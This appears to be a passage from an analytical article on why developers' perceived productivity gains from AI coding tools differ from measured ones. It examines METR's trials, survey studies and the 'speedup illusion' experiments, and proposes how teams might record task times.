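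The surveys and experiments also tend to cover different tools. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own, date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more without supervision. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, and some of that difference may reflect real improvement in the tools. METR concludes that it is hard to say how much surveys overestimate the gains.

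The method of counting probably favors the perceived results too. When a study had tested an effect statistically, Wittig and colleagues based its direction on whether the effect was significant. When a study gave the shares of people who chose each answer, they used the most common answer, and when it only described a tendency, they accepted the description. A trial that measured a sizable saving but was too small to rule out chance would therefore count as neutral, while a survey in which most people said they had saved time would count as positive. Google's trial with 96 developers could count as neutral for this reason. According to Borg and colleagues, it found an average speedup of 21%, which was not significant once the researchers allowed for developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

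Positive findings made up 82% of the tendencies but only 54% of the statistically tested effects. If the tested effects were mostly objective measures, as seems likely, the stricter rule explains some of the difference between 71% and 55%. The review also records only the direction of each result, so a survey in which people claimed to save 5% and a trial that measured a 50% saving would both count as positive.

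In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed a broader mix of sources, including research, company statements and journalism. They list the gap between self-reports and independent measurements as one of six patterns that explain why claims about AI coding conflict. They also warn that their sources span three generations of models, and that the studies with positive results used different tools from those with negative results.

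The reviewers write that METR's follow-up trial left the estimate for the returning programmers "essentially unchanged". The estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less, although the second figure is very uncertain. The reviewers may have overlooked the change of sign.

A reader can also mistake several mentions of one study for several findings. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that "recent studies" have found discrepancies between perceived and measured productivity among experienced developers, but cites only one.

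### Self-reports that disagree with each other

Survey answers can conflict with each other, even without measured speedups to compare them with. For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) asked engineers at the bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with Copilot and how much time it saved them in an average week. The analysis covers 2,898 engineers who answered at least one of the two questions, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 2,989. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week.

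Saving an hour in a 40-hour week is a 2.5% reduction, or a speedup of less than 1.03x, so a satisfied engineer may be reporting a very small time saving. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but estimated that they saved about half an hour a week at most, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and claimed savings was 0.34. In a simple linear model, satisfaction would explain only about 12% of the variation in claimed savings (0.34 squared).

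The highest available answer to the savings question was "2+ hours per week", so an engineer who believed Copilot saved eight hours, a fifth of the week, had to choose the same answer as one who believed it saved two. The options may also have suggested that a typical saving was small. Chen and colleagues had considered direct measures, such as how often engineers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but could not obtain them reliably for everyone. The survey therefore can't show whether the engineers' modest estimates were too high, too low or about right.

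Vukovic and colleagues at IBM surveyed 57 people at a technology company about AI coding assistants and found much larger reported gains. Of the 57, 44 reported a productivity gain of at least 25%, and 26 reported at least 50%. The 44 were 97.8% of those who answered the question about the size of the gain, but 77% of everyone surveyed, because about 12 people did not answer it. A 25% gain in output per hour would free eight hours of a 40-hour week, many times what most of the BNY Mellon engineers reported. The two companies' staff may have had different tools and different work. Without recorded times, we can't tell how much of the difference reflects time actually saved rather than how people estimated it.

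People can also report productivity gains while their experience of work gets worse. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Their ratings of how AI had changed their productivity stayed positive, while their ratings of mental effort and of their ability to concentrate without interruption worsened. Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined so that people would apply their own understanding of it, which could have been speed, the amount of code produced or the value of the work.

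Most people at BNY Mellon liked a tool that they said saved them little time. Vella and Blincoe's engineers felt more productive, but their work was becoming less pleasant. Satisfaction, felt productivity and estimated time savings are evidently separate, and a high score on one is poor evidence of a high score on another.

### What decides whether people guess too high or too low

Two of the studies above have both an estimate and a recorded time for the same quantity from the same people. METR's programmers overestimated their speed, and Peng and colleagues' freelancers probably underestimated theirs. In experiments with short, simple tasks, participants in Yu and colleagues' study expected AI to save them much more time than it did, and the 1,237 participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) expected a saving where there was none. Overestimates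 are more common in these studies, but the studies are too few and too different to show how often people in general guess too high.

The estimates in the two programming trials are similar, even though AI sped up one group and slowed down the other. Peng and colleagues' freelancers estimated a 35% gain. If they meant 35% more speed, they believed that Copilot had saved them 26% of their time, close to the 24% that METR's programmers forecast and the 20% they estimated afterwards. One explanation is that people who can't see how long a task would have taken without AI settle on a moderate, favorable figure regardless of AI's actual effect. They would then guess too low when AI helps a great deal and too high when it helps little or slows them down. The freelancers who didn't use Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who did, which supports this explanation.

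Two trials are not much evidence, and their estimates are less alike if the freelancers meant 35% less time. People also don't always estimate a saving of about a quarter. On short tasks, Yu and colleagues' participants predicted a saving of more than half. It is probably safer to conclude that estimates track the real effect poorly than that they are always the same.

If this explanation is right, the direction of the error depends mostly on how much AI really helps, which varies with the work. Michels and colleagues conjecture that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on large, established projects. The two trials fit this pattern, since the freelancers wrote a small program from scratch and METR's programmers changed projects that were about ten years old. But the trials also differed in the AI tools, the programmers' experience, how they were paid and how long the work took,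 and any of these could have affected both the real speedup and people's guesses about it. Michels and colleagues found no study designed to compare new and established code. Such a study, if it also asked programmers to estimate their speedup, would show whether the same people guess too low on new code and too high on established code.

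## Checking the recorded times: withheld tasks and parallel agents

When an estimate and a recorded time disagree, the error may be in the recorded time. Suppose a developer estimates that AI saves her 20% of her time, but a trial measures a saving of 5%. She could still be right if the trial left out the tasks where AI helps her most, or if it counted a full hour for a task that needed fifteen minutes of her attention. METR ran into both problems when it tried to repeat its first trial.

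### METR's late-2025 experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the 16 developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some small or recently started. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, tasks were randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI, and the developers logged their own time.

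| Group | Time change | 95% interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning developers (10) | -18% | -38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new developers (47) | -4% | -15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR writes the returning developers' result as "a speedup of -18%", meaning 18% less time. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the update, warns against citing the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

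Part of the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving in under a year may reflect who returned, because the first figure covers all 16 people in the first trial and the second covers only the ten who came back. It is also a little surprising that the new developers' estimated saving is smaller than the returning developers'. If AI helps most on young, small projects, as Michels and colleagues conjecture, the new group should have gained more. The two intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

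METR (2026) calls the data "an unreliable signal" of how AI tools now affect productivity. It believes that the true saving was probably larger than the recorded one and that developers were gaining more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the experiment very weak evidence of the size of that increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is a little firmer, saying that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration".

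The recorded times alone don't justify that confidence, because both late-2025 intervals include zero. METR also relies on its conversations with participants and on an argument about which people and tasks were missing. Participants in the first trial were wrong about whether AI was speeding them up, so the confidence has to depend mainly on the argument about missing data.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

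Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though they would be paid and could choose the tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so METR never saw tasks on which that developer expected AI to save 90% of the time.

Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI, and that AI would cut 70 of those hours by 5% and the other 30 by 60%.

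| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little | 70 | 66.5 | 5% |
| AI helps a lot | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| All work | 100 | 78.5 | 21.5% |

If she withholds all the tasks where AI helps a lot, the trial will show a time saving of 5%, and if she withholds half of them, it will show 14.7%. In both cases the recorded times are accurate and the random assignment is fair, but the result covers only the tasks she was willing to risk doing by hand. If she had told the researchers that AI saves her about a fifth of her time, they would have found, in the first case, a 15-point perception gap that doesn't exist.

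Withheld tasks create a false gap in this way only when the estimate covers work that the records leave out. In its first trial, METR asked programmers about the tasks they had done in the study, so the estimated and measured speedups described the same work. Most survey respondents instead estimate how much AI speeds up their job in general, which can include work that the records leave out.

The size of the bias depends on how much time AI would have saved on the withheld tasks, and the only evidence that it would have saved a lot is that the developers expected it to. Their expectations have some value, since the programmers in METR's first trial did better with AI on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. Withheld tasks probably gain more from AI than submitted ones, but they may gain much less than the developers think. If AI cut the 30 hours in the example by 20% rather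 than 60%, the true overall saving would be 9.5%.

We know even less about the developers who stayed away. METR assumes that they expect the most from AI, but some may refuse to work without it because they find the work more pleasant with it. One developer from the original group said they were torn about returning because they liked using AI. Developers like that might gain no more speed than those who joined. METR adds that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But it also says that the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose speedup may be the most interesting.

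METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who dislikes working without AI might accept it at the higher rate but not at the lower one. METR believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason developers stayed out of the study or withheld tasks, and that the pay cut contributed. Because the pay fell while the tools improved, the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

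### Tasks that developers abandoned or did differently

Developers could also leave a task unfinished after the coin toss, and some did so more often when they had to work without AI. One finished none of the no-AI tasks. Leaving unfinished tasks out of the comparison can make a speedup look like a slowdown. Suppose a developer forecasts that each of several tasks will take an hour by hand, but only half do and the rest take three hours. With AI, the one-hour tasks take 50 minutes and the three-hour tasks take 100. The average is 120 minutes without AI and 75 with it, a saving of 37.5%. If she gives up on every three-hour task that she has to do by hand, the finished no-AI tasks average 60 minutes, and AI appears to make her 25% slower. Adjusting for her forecasts, as METR did in its first trial, would not help, because she expected all the tasks to take equally long.

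A developer who has relied on AI for a year may be out of practice at working without it. If her no-AI tasks take longer than they did before she had the tools, the trial would instead overstate how much faster she has become since adopting them. METR does not list this among the trial's problems, but one participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

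Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. The code could be better or worse, with more or less documentation and testing. If a developer uses AI to add tests she would have skipped without it, the recorded times understate how much AI helped her. If she submits code she doesn't understand, they may overstate it, because the extra work this causes comes after the recorded time ends.

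*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested whether people who use coding agents have trouble with their code later. Participants who had worked with an agent answered questions about their code, then extended it without the agent. Novices who used agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts, but understood it less well. Agent users were better at extending their code, but this advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the original code. A trial that timed only the first task would not have shown the difference in understanding.

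### Timing work with parallel agents

In the first trial, a programmer's active time was a reasonable measure of how long a task took. With agents, it matters much more whether developers record active time or total elapsed time. Suppose a task takes a developer 50 minutes alone. With an agent it takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but she spends only 15 of them writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent works unattended for the other 45. AI made the task 20% longer by elapsed time (a 0.83x speedup) but saved 70% of her active time (a 3.3x speedup).

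Which figure is better depends on what she does while the agent works. If she waits, the task takes the full hour, ten minutes longer than it would have without AI. If she spends those 45 minutes on a second task at her normal speed, she does 95 minutes' worth of unaided work in 60, a saving of 37%. To save the full 70%, she would have to keep agents busy on four such tasks at once, dividing her attention perfectly and losing no time when she switched.

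Several developers in METR's late-2025 experiment had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. If they logged the full elapsed time, the records understate the time saved. If they logged only the time they spent on the task, the records leave out idle waiting and the effort of picking the task up again.

Timing each task separately also misses some of the benefit. If an agent frees 45 minutes of a developer's time and she spends them on a task where AI is not allowed, neither task's record shows the gain. Measuring everything she finishes in a week would capture it.

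In a note on transcripts of coding sessions, METR tested a way to measure a person's working time when several agents run at once. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window once if the person had typed at least one message in it, no matter how many sessions they were active in. This avoids counting an hour three times because three agents were running, but it is coarse. If the developer in the example spent her 15 minutes in three five-minute bursts, each in its own window, the method would record 30 minutes of work, and the saving would be 40%. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing might not count at all.

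Of the seven METR staff whose transcripts the note covers, the one with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between one and 1.5. Running more agents may have caused the larger saving, but seven people are too few to establish that, and METR warns that the extra tasks may have been worth less. METR concludes that trials in which developers complete one issue at a time may understate what AI can do, and that future trials should let people work on several issues at once or on larger ones that can be split among agents.

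### Looking for larger gains in the same data

METR published the data from the late-2025 experiment, so others could check whether some tasks or developers gained much more than the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 post by an author writing as TFD, examines this question. Losing some people and tasks from the experiment would matter little if gains were about the same everywhere, but if gains varied a great deal, those missing could have gains far above the average.

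TFD estimates that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A model that also lets the effect of AI vary by developer gives an average saving of 7%, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

These rough results suggest that gains vary and that developers can partly tell where they will be larger. TFD tried other ways of dividing the tasks and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced larger differences, which makes the contrast between 12% and 5% look stronger than it would in a fresh test. The cutoff also favors long tasks, since an hour saved on a ten-hour job counts as a large expected gain, while 20 minutes saved on a half-hour job does not. TFD gives no measure of uncertainty, and with about 14 tasks per developer, the estimate for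 any one person could easily be wrong.

TFD also roughly estimates what the experiment would have found if no developers or tasks were missing. Assuming that half the data is missing, and that this half resembles the most favorable tasks and the developer who gained the most in the remaining half, it calculates a time saving of about 20%. TFD presents this as a deliberately generous illustration, but it may not be an upper limit, because AI could have sped up the withheld tasks more than any that developers submitted.

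Averages of this kind also depend on how a study weights its tasks. According to TFD, METR appears to have used the same type of regression as in its first trial, which compares the logarithms of times and so averages proportional changes, giving every task equal weight. In the example of 100 hours of work, if all the tasks were equally long and none were withheld, this regression would find a saving of about 27%, while total hours fall by only 21.5%. A developer's claim about her week should be compared with the fall in total hours.

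### Experiments that avoid these problems

METR has proposed several ways to measure productivity now that many developers refuse to work without AI. Each fixes some of the problems above but has its own drawbacks.

| Design | What it repairs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial with higher pay | Refusals, withheld and abandoned tasks | More money; leaves out long projects |
| Same fixed task for everyone | Choice of tasks; differences in the finished work | Further from real work; each person may do only one task |
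| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Withheld tasks; time freed on one task and used on another | More people refuse; large differences between people hide the effect |
| Analyzing transcripts of normal work | Refusals, since nobody has to give up AI | Someone or something must guess the time without AI |

Developers in a short trial have to give up AI for days instead of months, and higher pay makes that easier to accept. If tasks average two hours, as they did in the first trial, raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour raises the cost of 800 tasks from $80,000 to $240,000. A trial of a few days is also too short to show how people organize a month's work around agents.

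If researchers randomize developers instead of tasks, each developer can use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody has a reason to hold back particular tasks, and the researchers can measure a whole week's work, including what the developer does while agents run. But METR expects this design to be worse at detecting effects, and it expects more people to refuse to take part because they may have to do without AI for the entire trial.

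The second problem is that differences in how fast developers work get mixed up with the effect of AI. Suppose someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 65% longer to do the same work, which is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. With 28 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 28), or about 0.13. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. If the trial found a saving of 20%, the interval would run from 38% less time to 4% more, even if the researchers had measured every person's speed perfectly. Participants who ignore their assignment, as some of Butler and colleagues' engineers did, make any real difference even harder to detect.

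In a fixed-task study, everyone gets the same problem, as with Peng and colleagues' web server. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids refusals altogether because everyone works with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each participant eight hours of active human time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

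Because the participants compete on the same score, a faster result can't come from doing an easier task or accepting a worse result, and the limit on active human time fixes in advance which time is measured. But the 1.8x compares two AI models, so it is not a speedup over working by hand. To get that, researchers would have to multiply it by the speedup from Opus 4.6 over no AI on the same task, and measuring that would again run into the problem of people who won't work without AI. The pilot also covers only one well-defined task with a number to optimize, where newer models may have an unusual advantage.

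Researchers can use transcripts to study normal work without asking anyone to change it. METR's note uses the seven staff's 5,305 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR instructed the model to ignore failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. Dividing these estimates by the time from the ten-minute windows gave multipliers from about 1.5x to 13x.

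METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain. It compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, with the model's estimates mostly higher. Several staff also estimated at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made them, and every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. METR concludes that the transcript method overestimates the gain, which is more plausible than that the staff underestimated it.

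Epoch AI, a research institute, applied a similar method to the code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's Codex repository. Three AI models estimated how long each change would take an engineer without AI. The share of contributor-days (one person's output on one day) estimated to require at least 24 hours of work without AI rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The models agreed well on which changes were larger, but for the typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. It also had no record of how many hours the contributors worked, so the trend could partly reflect longer working days.

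METR also plans to improve its questionnaires and keep testing how well agents complete tasks on their own, neither of which requires a group without AI. The blog post on METR's update expresses doubt that anyone can now design an effective controlled experiment, because so many people use the tools. That seems too pessimistic for short trials or comparisons between models, but it may well be right about experiments in which developers spend months working half the time without AI.

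### What a team should record

A team that wants to compare its estimates with its recorded times can avoid many of these problems by filling in a short form for each task. Before starting, the developer describes the task and forecasts how long it would take with and without AI. She does this even for tasks she refuses to do without AI, which she marks as withheld. For each of the other tasks, a coin toss decides whether she can use AI.

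The team can use the list of withheld tasks to work out how wrong its result could be. In the 100-hour example, the measured saving on the timed tasks is 5%, and 30 hours' worth of work was withheld. If AI saves nothing on the withheld work, the overall saving is 3.5%. If it saves the 60% that the developer expects, the overall saving is 21.5%. The range is wide, but a claim of 40% would be outside it.

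While she works, the developer should record both the time from start to finish and the time that needed her attention. METR (2026), in a note on how to interpret its measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, says that to work out a real speedup, researchers would have to time prompting, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code by hand. It says this takes detailed sources such as logs from the coding tool or screen recordings. The team should also note what the developer did while she waited, and keep a total for the week, so that time freed on one task is counted.

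As soon as she finishes, and before she looks at the clock, she writes down how long she thinks the task took and how long it would have taken without AI. METR asked its staff for a single number, how many times faster they had been. Recording both times is more useful because it shows where an error comes from. Suppose she thinks the task took 60 minutes and would have taken 120 by hand, a saving of 50%. The clock shows 90 minutes, so the saving is only 25% even if she is right about the 120. If comparable tasks she did by hand averaged 100 minutes, the saving is 10%. Of the 40-point gap, 25 points come from misjudging the time she spent and 15 from misjudging the time without AI. If she sees the clock first, her estimate will probably move toward 90, hiding the larger error.

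She should make the same estimates after tasks done without AI. If she also thinks that 90 minutes of unaided work took 60, she underestimates time in general, and AI has little to do with the error.

A small team can learn whether its developers misjudge their time with AI much sooner than it can learn whether AI saves time. METR's first trial needed 246 tasks to get a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. With 60 similar tasks, a measured saving of 20% would have an interval from about 42% less time to 9% more, so the team could not be sure that AI helped. Comparing estimated and recorded times does not require assigning tasks at random, and a few weeks of work may be enough to show whether developers consistently underestimate how long they spend with AI.

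The form should stay open after a reviewer accepts the code so that repair time can be added. If a change took one hour with AI and two hours to repair the following month, its recorded time should be three hours. Repairs to work done by hand should be counted the same way.

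## Finding why AI-assisted work feels faster: effort, waiting, enjoyment and memory

In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. Faulty time records can make such a gap appear where none exists, but they probably don't explain this one. Researchers and participants have suggested several reasons for errors like this. Work with AI may take less effort, and people may mistake ease for speed. They may not count the minutes they spend waiting for the AI or checking its output. They may also enjoy the work more, remember the times when AI helped most, or overestimate how long the job would have taken by hand.

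Memories of earlier tasks can distort a forecast, but the experience of doing the task can't, because the forecast comes first. Both can distort a retrospective estimate. Of effort, waiting, enjoyment and memory, researchers have studied only effort in experiments, and those experiments mostly measured forecasts. The evidence on the other three comes from METR's screen recordings and interviews, and from what participants wrote afterwards.

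### Effort

*Subjective effort* is how demanding work feels to the person doing it. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In the version used in the studies below, people rate from 1 to 7 how mentally demanding the task was, how rushed they felt, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work, and how stressed or discouraged they were. The score is the average of the five ratings, with the rating of how well they did reversed so that a higher score always means more effort.

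*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a Stanford-led paper, reports an experiment with 1,237 people and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or explaining how to boil an egg. The 836 people who did some of the tasks were randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a hidden timer recorded how long each task took. The other 401 read the tasks and predicted how long they would take.

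The forecasters expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. Their forecasts for unaided work were within about three seconds of the recorded times on average, but the tasks done with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than forecast. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks and no significant time on the easy ones. The people who used AI still rated the work 0.61 points lower for effort than those who worked alone. Effort ratings were statistically significantly lower with AI on 15 of the 24 tasks, while AI significantly shortened only three.

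Some forecasters predicted how long the tasks would take with help from "another participant", whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected this person to save them only 17 seconds, so the optimism was mostly about AI rather than help in general.

Yu and colleagues, the same team, also ran three experiments with 2,691 people, using the same chatbot model and similar tasks. One experiment repeated the comparison of forecasts and recorded times on a larger scale, with 600 forecasters and 1,001 people doing the tasks. It also asked the forecasters to predict their effort scores. Yu and colleagues say that a *speedup illusion* exists when

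t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

Here t_H is the average time a task takes a person working alone, t_A is the average time with AI, and hats mark predictions. In words, people expect AI to save more time than it does. The researchers define an illusion about effort the same way, with effort scores in place of times.

| | Alone, predicted | Alone, actual | With AI, predicted | With AI, actual | Predicted saving | Actual saving |
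|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 99.0 | 93.7 | 43.3 | 86.2 | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 1.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The forecasters expected to work about 2.3 times as fast with AI, but the recorded times show a speedup of 1.09x. That saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower.

One inequality in the paper, t̂_A > t_A, would mean that people expected AI-assisted work to take longer than it did. The sign is reversed, because people predicted 43.3 seconds and the work took 86.2 seconds.

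#### What the forecasters left out

Yu and colleagues divided the time people spent using AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading and using the reply. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the reply took 37.6. The forecasters had expected the whole task to take 43.3 seconds, less than people spent on the prompt alone. They may have pictured the answer appearing and thought little about the work of writing the prompt and using the reply.

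Reading the replies can take a lot of time. In a logic puzzle from the smaller study, participants had to build an argument with the same structure as an example. AI added nearly two minutes to the task, though forecasters had expected it to save more than two. People spent 114 seconds longer on the replies than on their prompts, because GPT-4o often gave long, hard-to-follow answers. One participant called the reply "a bit abstruse" and asked for something simpler.

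*Cognitive offloading* offers two other explanations, drawn from research on how people perceive time. One is that people's sense of a future period grows more slowly than the period itself. This would shorten forecasts of unaided work too, but those forecasts were accurate. The other is that people lack a vivid picture of what working with AI is like. If so, people who use AI often should make better forecasts, but how often participants used it did not predict the size of their error.

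#### Whether ease causes the error

The researchers suggest that people conflate saving effort with saving time. Writing a prompt and reading the answer can take as long as doing the job, but feel like less work. Some of their results fit this idea. The less forecasters enjoyed thinking, the more time they expected AI to save, about five seconds more for each point lower on a five-point scale. Copying the task's instructions into the chatbot also made the work feel slightly easier without making it significantly faster.

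The errors in the table are harder to explain this way, because people who judged time by effort should have misjudged both in the same places. Their forecasts of effort with AI were almost exactly right, but their forecasts of time with AI were half the true figure. For unaided work, they overestimated the effort by 0.30 points but did not significantly overestimate the time. In the smaller study, the correlation between a task's effort score and its recorded time was only 0.26, so effort would explain about 7% of the variation in time.

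The forecasters had not done the tasks when they made their predictions, so finding those tasks easy can't be what misled them. The people who did the tasks rated their effort, but the researchers didn't ask them how long they thought the tasks had taken. The experiments therefore show that AI can make work easier without making it much faster, and that people expect it to make work much faster, but they don't show that the ease causes the expectation.

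AI did not always reduce effort either. In the other two experiments, people could choose whether to use the chatbot. In one, 498 people did four tasks each, and those who used AI were no faster and reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). In the other, with 592 people, those who chose AI took seven seconds longer and again reported slightly more effort. These comparisons are weaker than the randomized one, because people may have turned to AI when they found a task hard. But these experiments were the closest to normal use, and AI users in them did not report the saving in effort that is supposed to mislead people.

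People also underestimated how often they would use AI. Forecasters said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but participants used it for 47%. Almost nobody predicted they would ask a chatbot to add 27 and 56, but more than a fifth of participants did.

#### Whether experience corrects the error

In the experiment with 592 people, the researchers assigned most participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. A control group that skipped the first two tasks behaved much like the people who had started alone, which suggests that starting with AI made people use it more later.

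Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the tasks were faster to do alone. Both groups leaned toward agreeing, which was correct, but those who had started with AI agreed about a third of a point less, so a little experience had made their judgment slightly worse. METR's programmers had far more experience and were still wrong about the direction of the effect at the end.

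Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, in which people use AI because they overestimate it and overestimate it more because they use it. The evidence covers only a few minutes. They acknowledge that people may have stuck with the method they had just used. Someone who has just chosen AI also has a reason to call that choice sensible. Nobody has shown that the loop continues over weeks, when people have more chances to notice that a task is taking a long time.

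#### How far these experiments apply to longer work

Mostly different people made the forecasts and did the tasks, although 307 people took part in both halves of the larger comparison. The researchers separated the two groups because anyone who had already seen a task would do it faster. The illusion is therefore a difference between two averages, and we can't say how many individuals had it or how strongly.

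All the tasks took under five minutes, and participants had little reason to hurry. In the comparison of forecasts and recorded times, everyone in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one prompt, even for a sum they could do in their heads. A prompt that takes 49 seconds is more than half of an 86-second task, but less than 1% of a two-hour one. The error is therefore probably a different size in programming, where prompts are longer and more numerous, but each saves more work. Programmers may well also leave prompting and checking out of their forecasts, since METR's programmers forecast their unaided time accurately but their time with AI much too low.

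In METR's study of real work, programmers rated the effort each task had taken from 1 (minimal) to 5 (maximum). But when Becker and colleagues discuss whether ease explains the continued use of AI, they rely on interviews, which were mixed. One programmer said that work with AI "felt like less effort". Another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems" when he used it. A third noticed no difference in effort or approach. If ease were the main cause of the gap between perceived and measured speedups, programmers who rated their AI tasks as easiest should have overestimated the speedup the most. Sixteen programmers are too few to settle this, but the comparison would be a more direct test than the interviews.

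A result from outside the trial suggests that ease doesn't fully explain why AI-assisted work feels faster. The engineers Vella and Blincoe studied kept feeling more productive with AI even as their ratings of mental effort got worse.

### Waiting

An AI tool often takes seconds or minutes to produce its output. If people don't count this waiting time, work with AI will seem shorter than it was. METR's screen recordings show how much time could go uncounted.

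METR's staff and hired labelers marked what programmers were doing in 143 hours of recordings, to within about ten seconds, using categories such as writing code, reading, prompting an AI, waiting for it or reviewing its output. After they dropped some recordings, including broken ones and cases of cheating, 84 hours covering 74 tasks remained. AI was allowed on 44 of those tasks, and on these the programmers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output.

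Suppose the programmers forgot all of this when they estimated the speedup. A task that takes 100 minutes by hand takes 119 with AI, since AI added 19%. Removing 13% of the 119 leaves about 104:

1.19 × (1 − 0.04 − 0.09) = 1.19 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04

The task should still have felt 4% longer than doing it by hand, but the programmers said it was 20% shorter. For 119 minutes to seem like 80, they would have had to forget a third of the time they spent. Waiting alone accounts for less than five minutes.

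The 4% figure for waiting may be too low. The labelers started with the shorter recordings, and many programmers didn't record small changes made after a review. The researchers also dropped recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the programmer had logged, and in some of these the programmer may have lost track of time. But even if waiting were four times as common as the recordings suggest, forgetting all the waiting and reviewing would produce a felt time saving of only 11%.

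Waiting can also lead to distraction. The programmers spent a somewhat higher share of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen, when AI was allowed. One told the researchers that he spent the waits on Twitter, while another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. A third wrote after the trial that he used to open social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished, though he had been more conscientious during the study. Such distraction would slow AI-assisted work, and people would overestimate their speed if they didn't count the time they lost to it.

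The programmers' time logs show nearly the same slowdown as the screen recordings, which suggests that they left little out when a task was fresh in their minds. If they had left out long stretches of waiting and distraction in the AI group, the logs would show a smaller slowdown than the recordings. Any forgetting must have happened later, between logging a task and filling in the exit survey.

#### What psychologists know about judging time

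Research on time judgment gives another reason to doubt that uncounted waiting is the main cause. Mental demands tend to have opposite effects on how long a period seems as it passes and how long it seems in memory. When people are keeping track of time, a demanding task draws their attention away from it, so the period seems shorter. When they look back without having kept track, a period with more events tends to seem longer because there is more to remember.

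An empty wait therefore usually feels long while it lasts, since the person has little to attend to except the time. In a queue, for example, idle minutes seem longer than occupied ones. The effect can reverse over intervals of a second or so, which people often judge as longer when they are filled with sound than when they are silent. But a programmer who spends a minute watching an AI produce code is more like someone in a queue, and should tend to overestimate the minute.

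Waiting could make work with AI seem shorter in at least two cases. The programmer may do something absorbing during the wait and not count that time as part of the task. Or they may judge the work weeks later, when they remember almost nothing of the wait. Some of METR's exit interviews took place weeks after the last task, so the second case may have applied there. Nobody has tested either case with AI tools.

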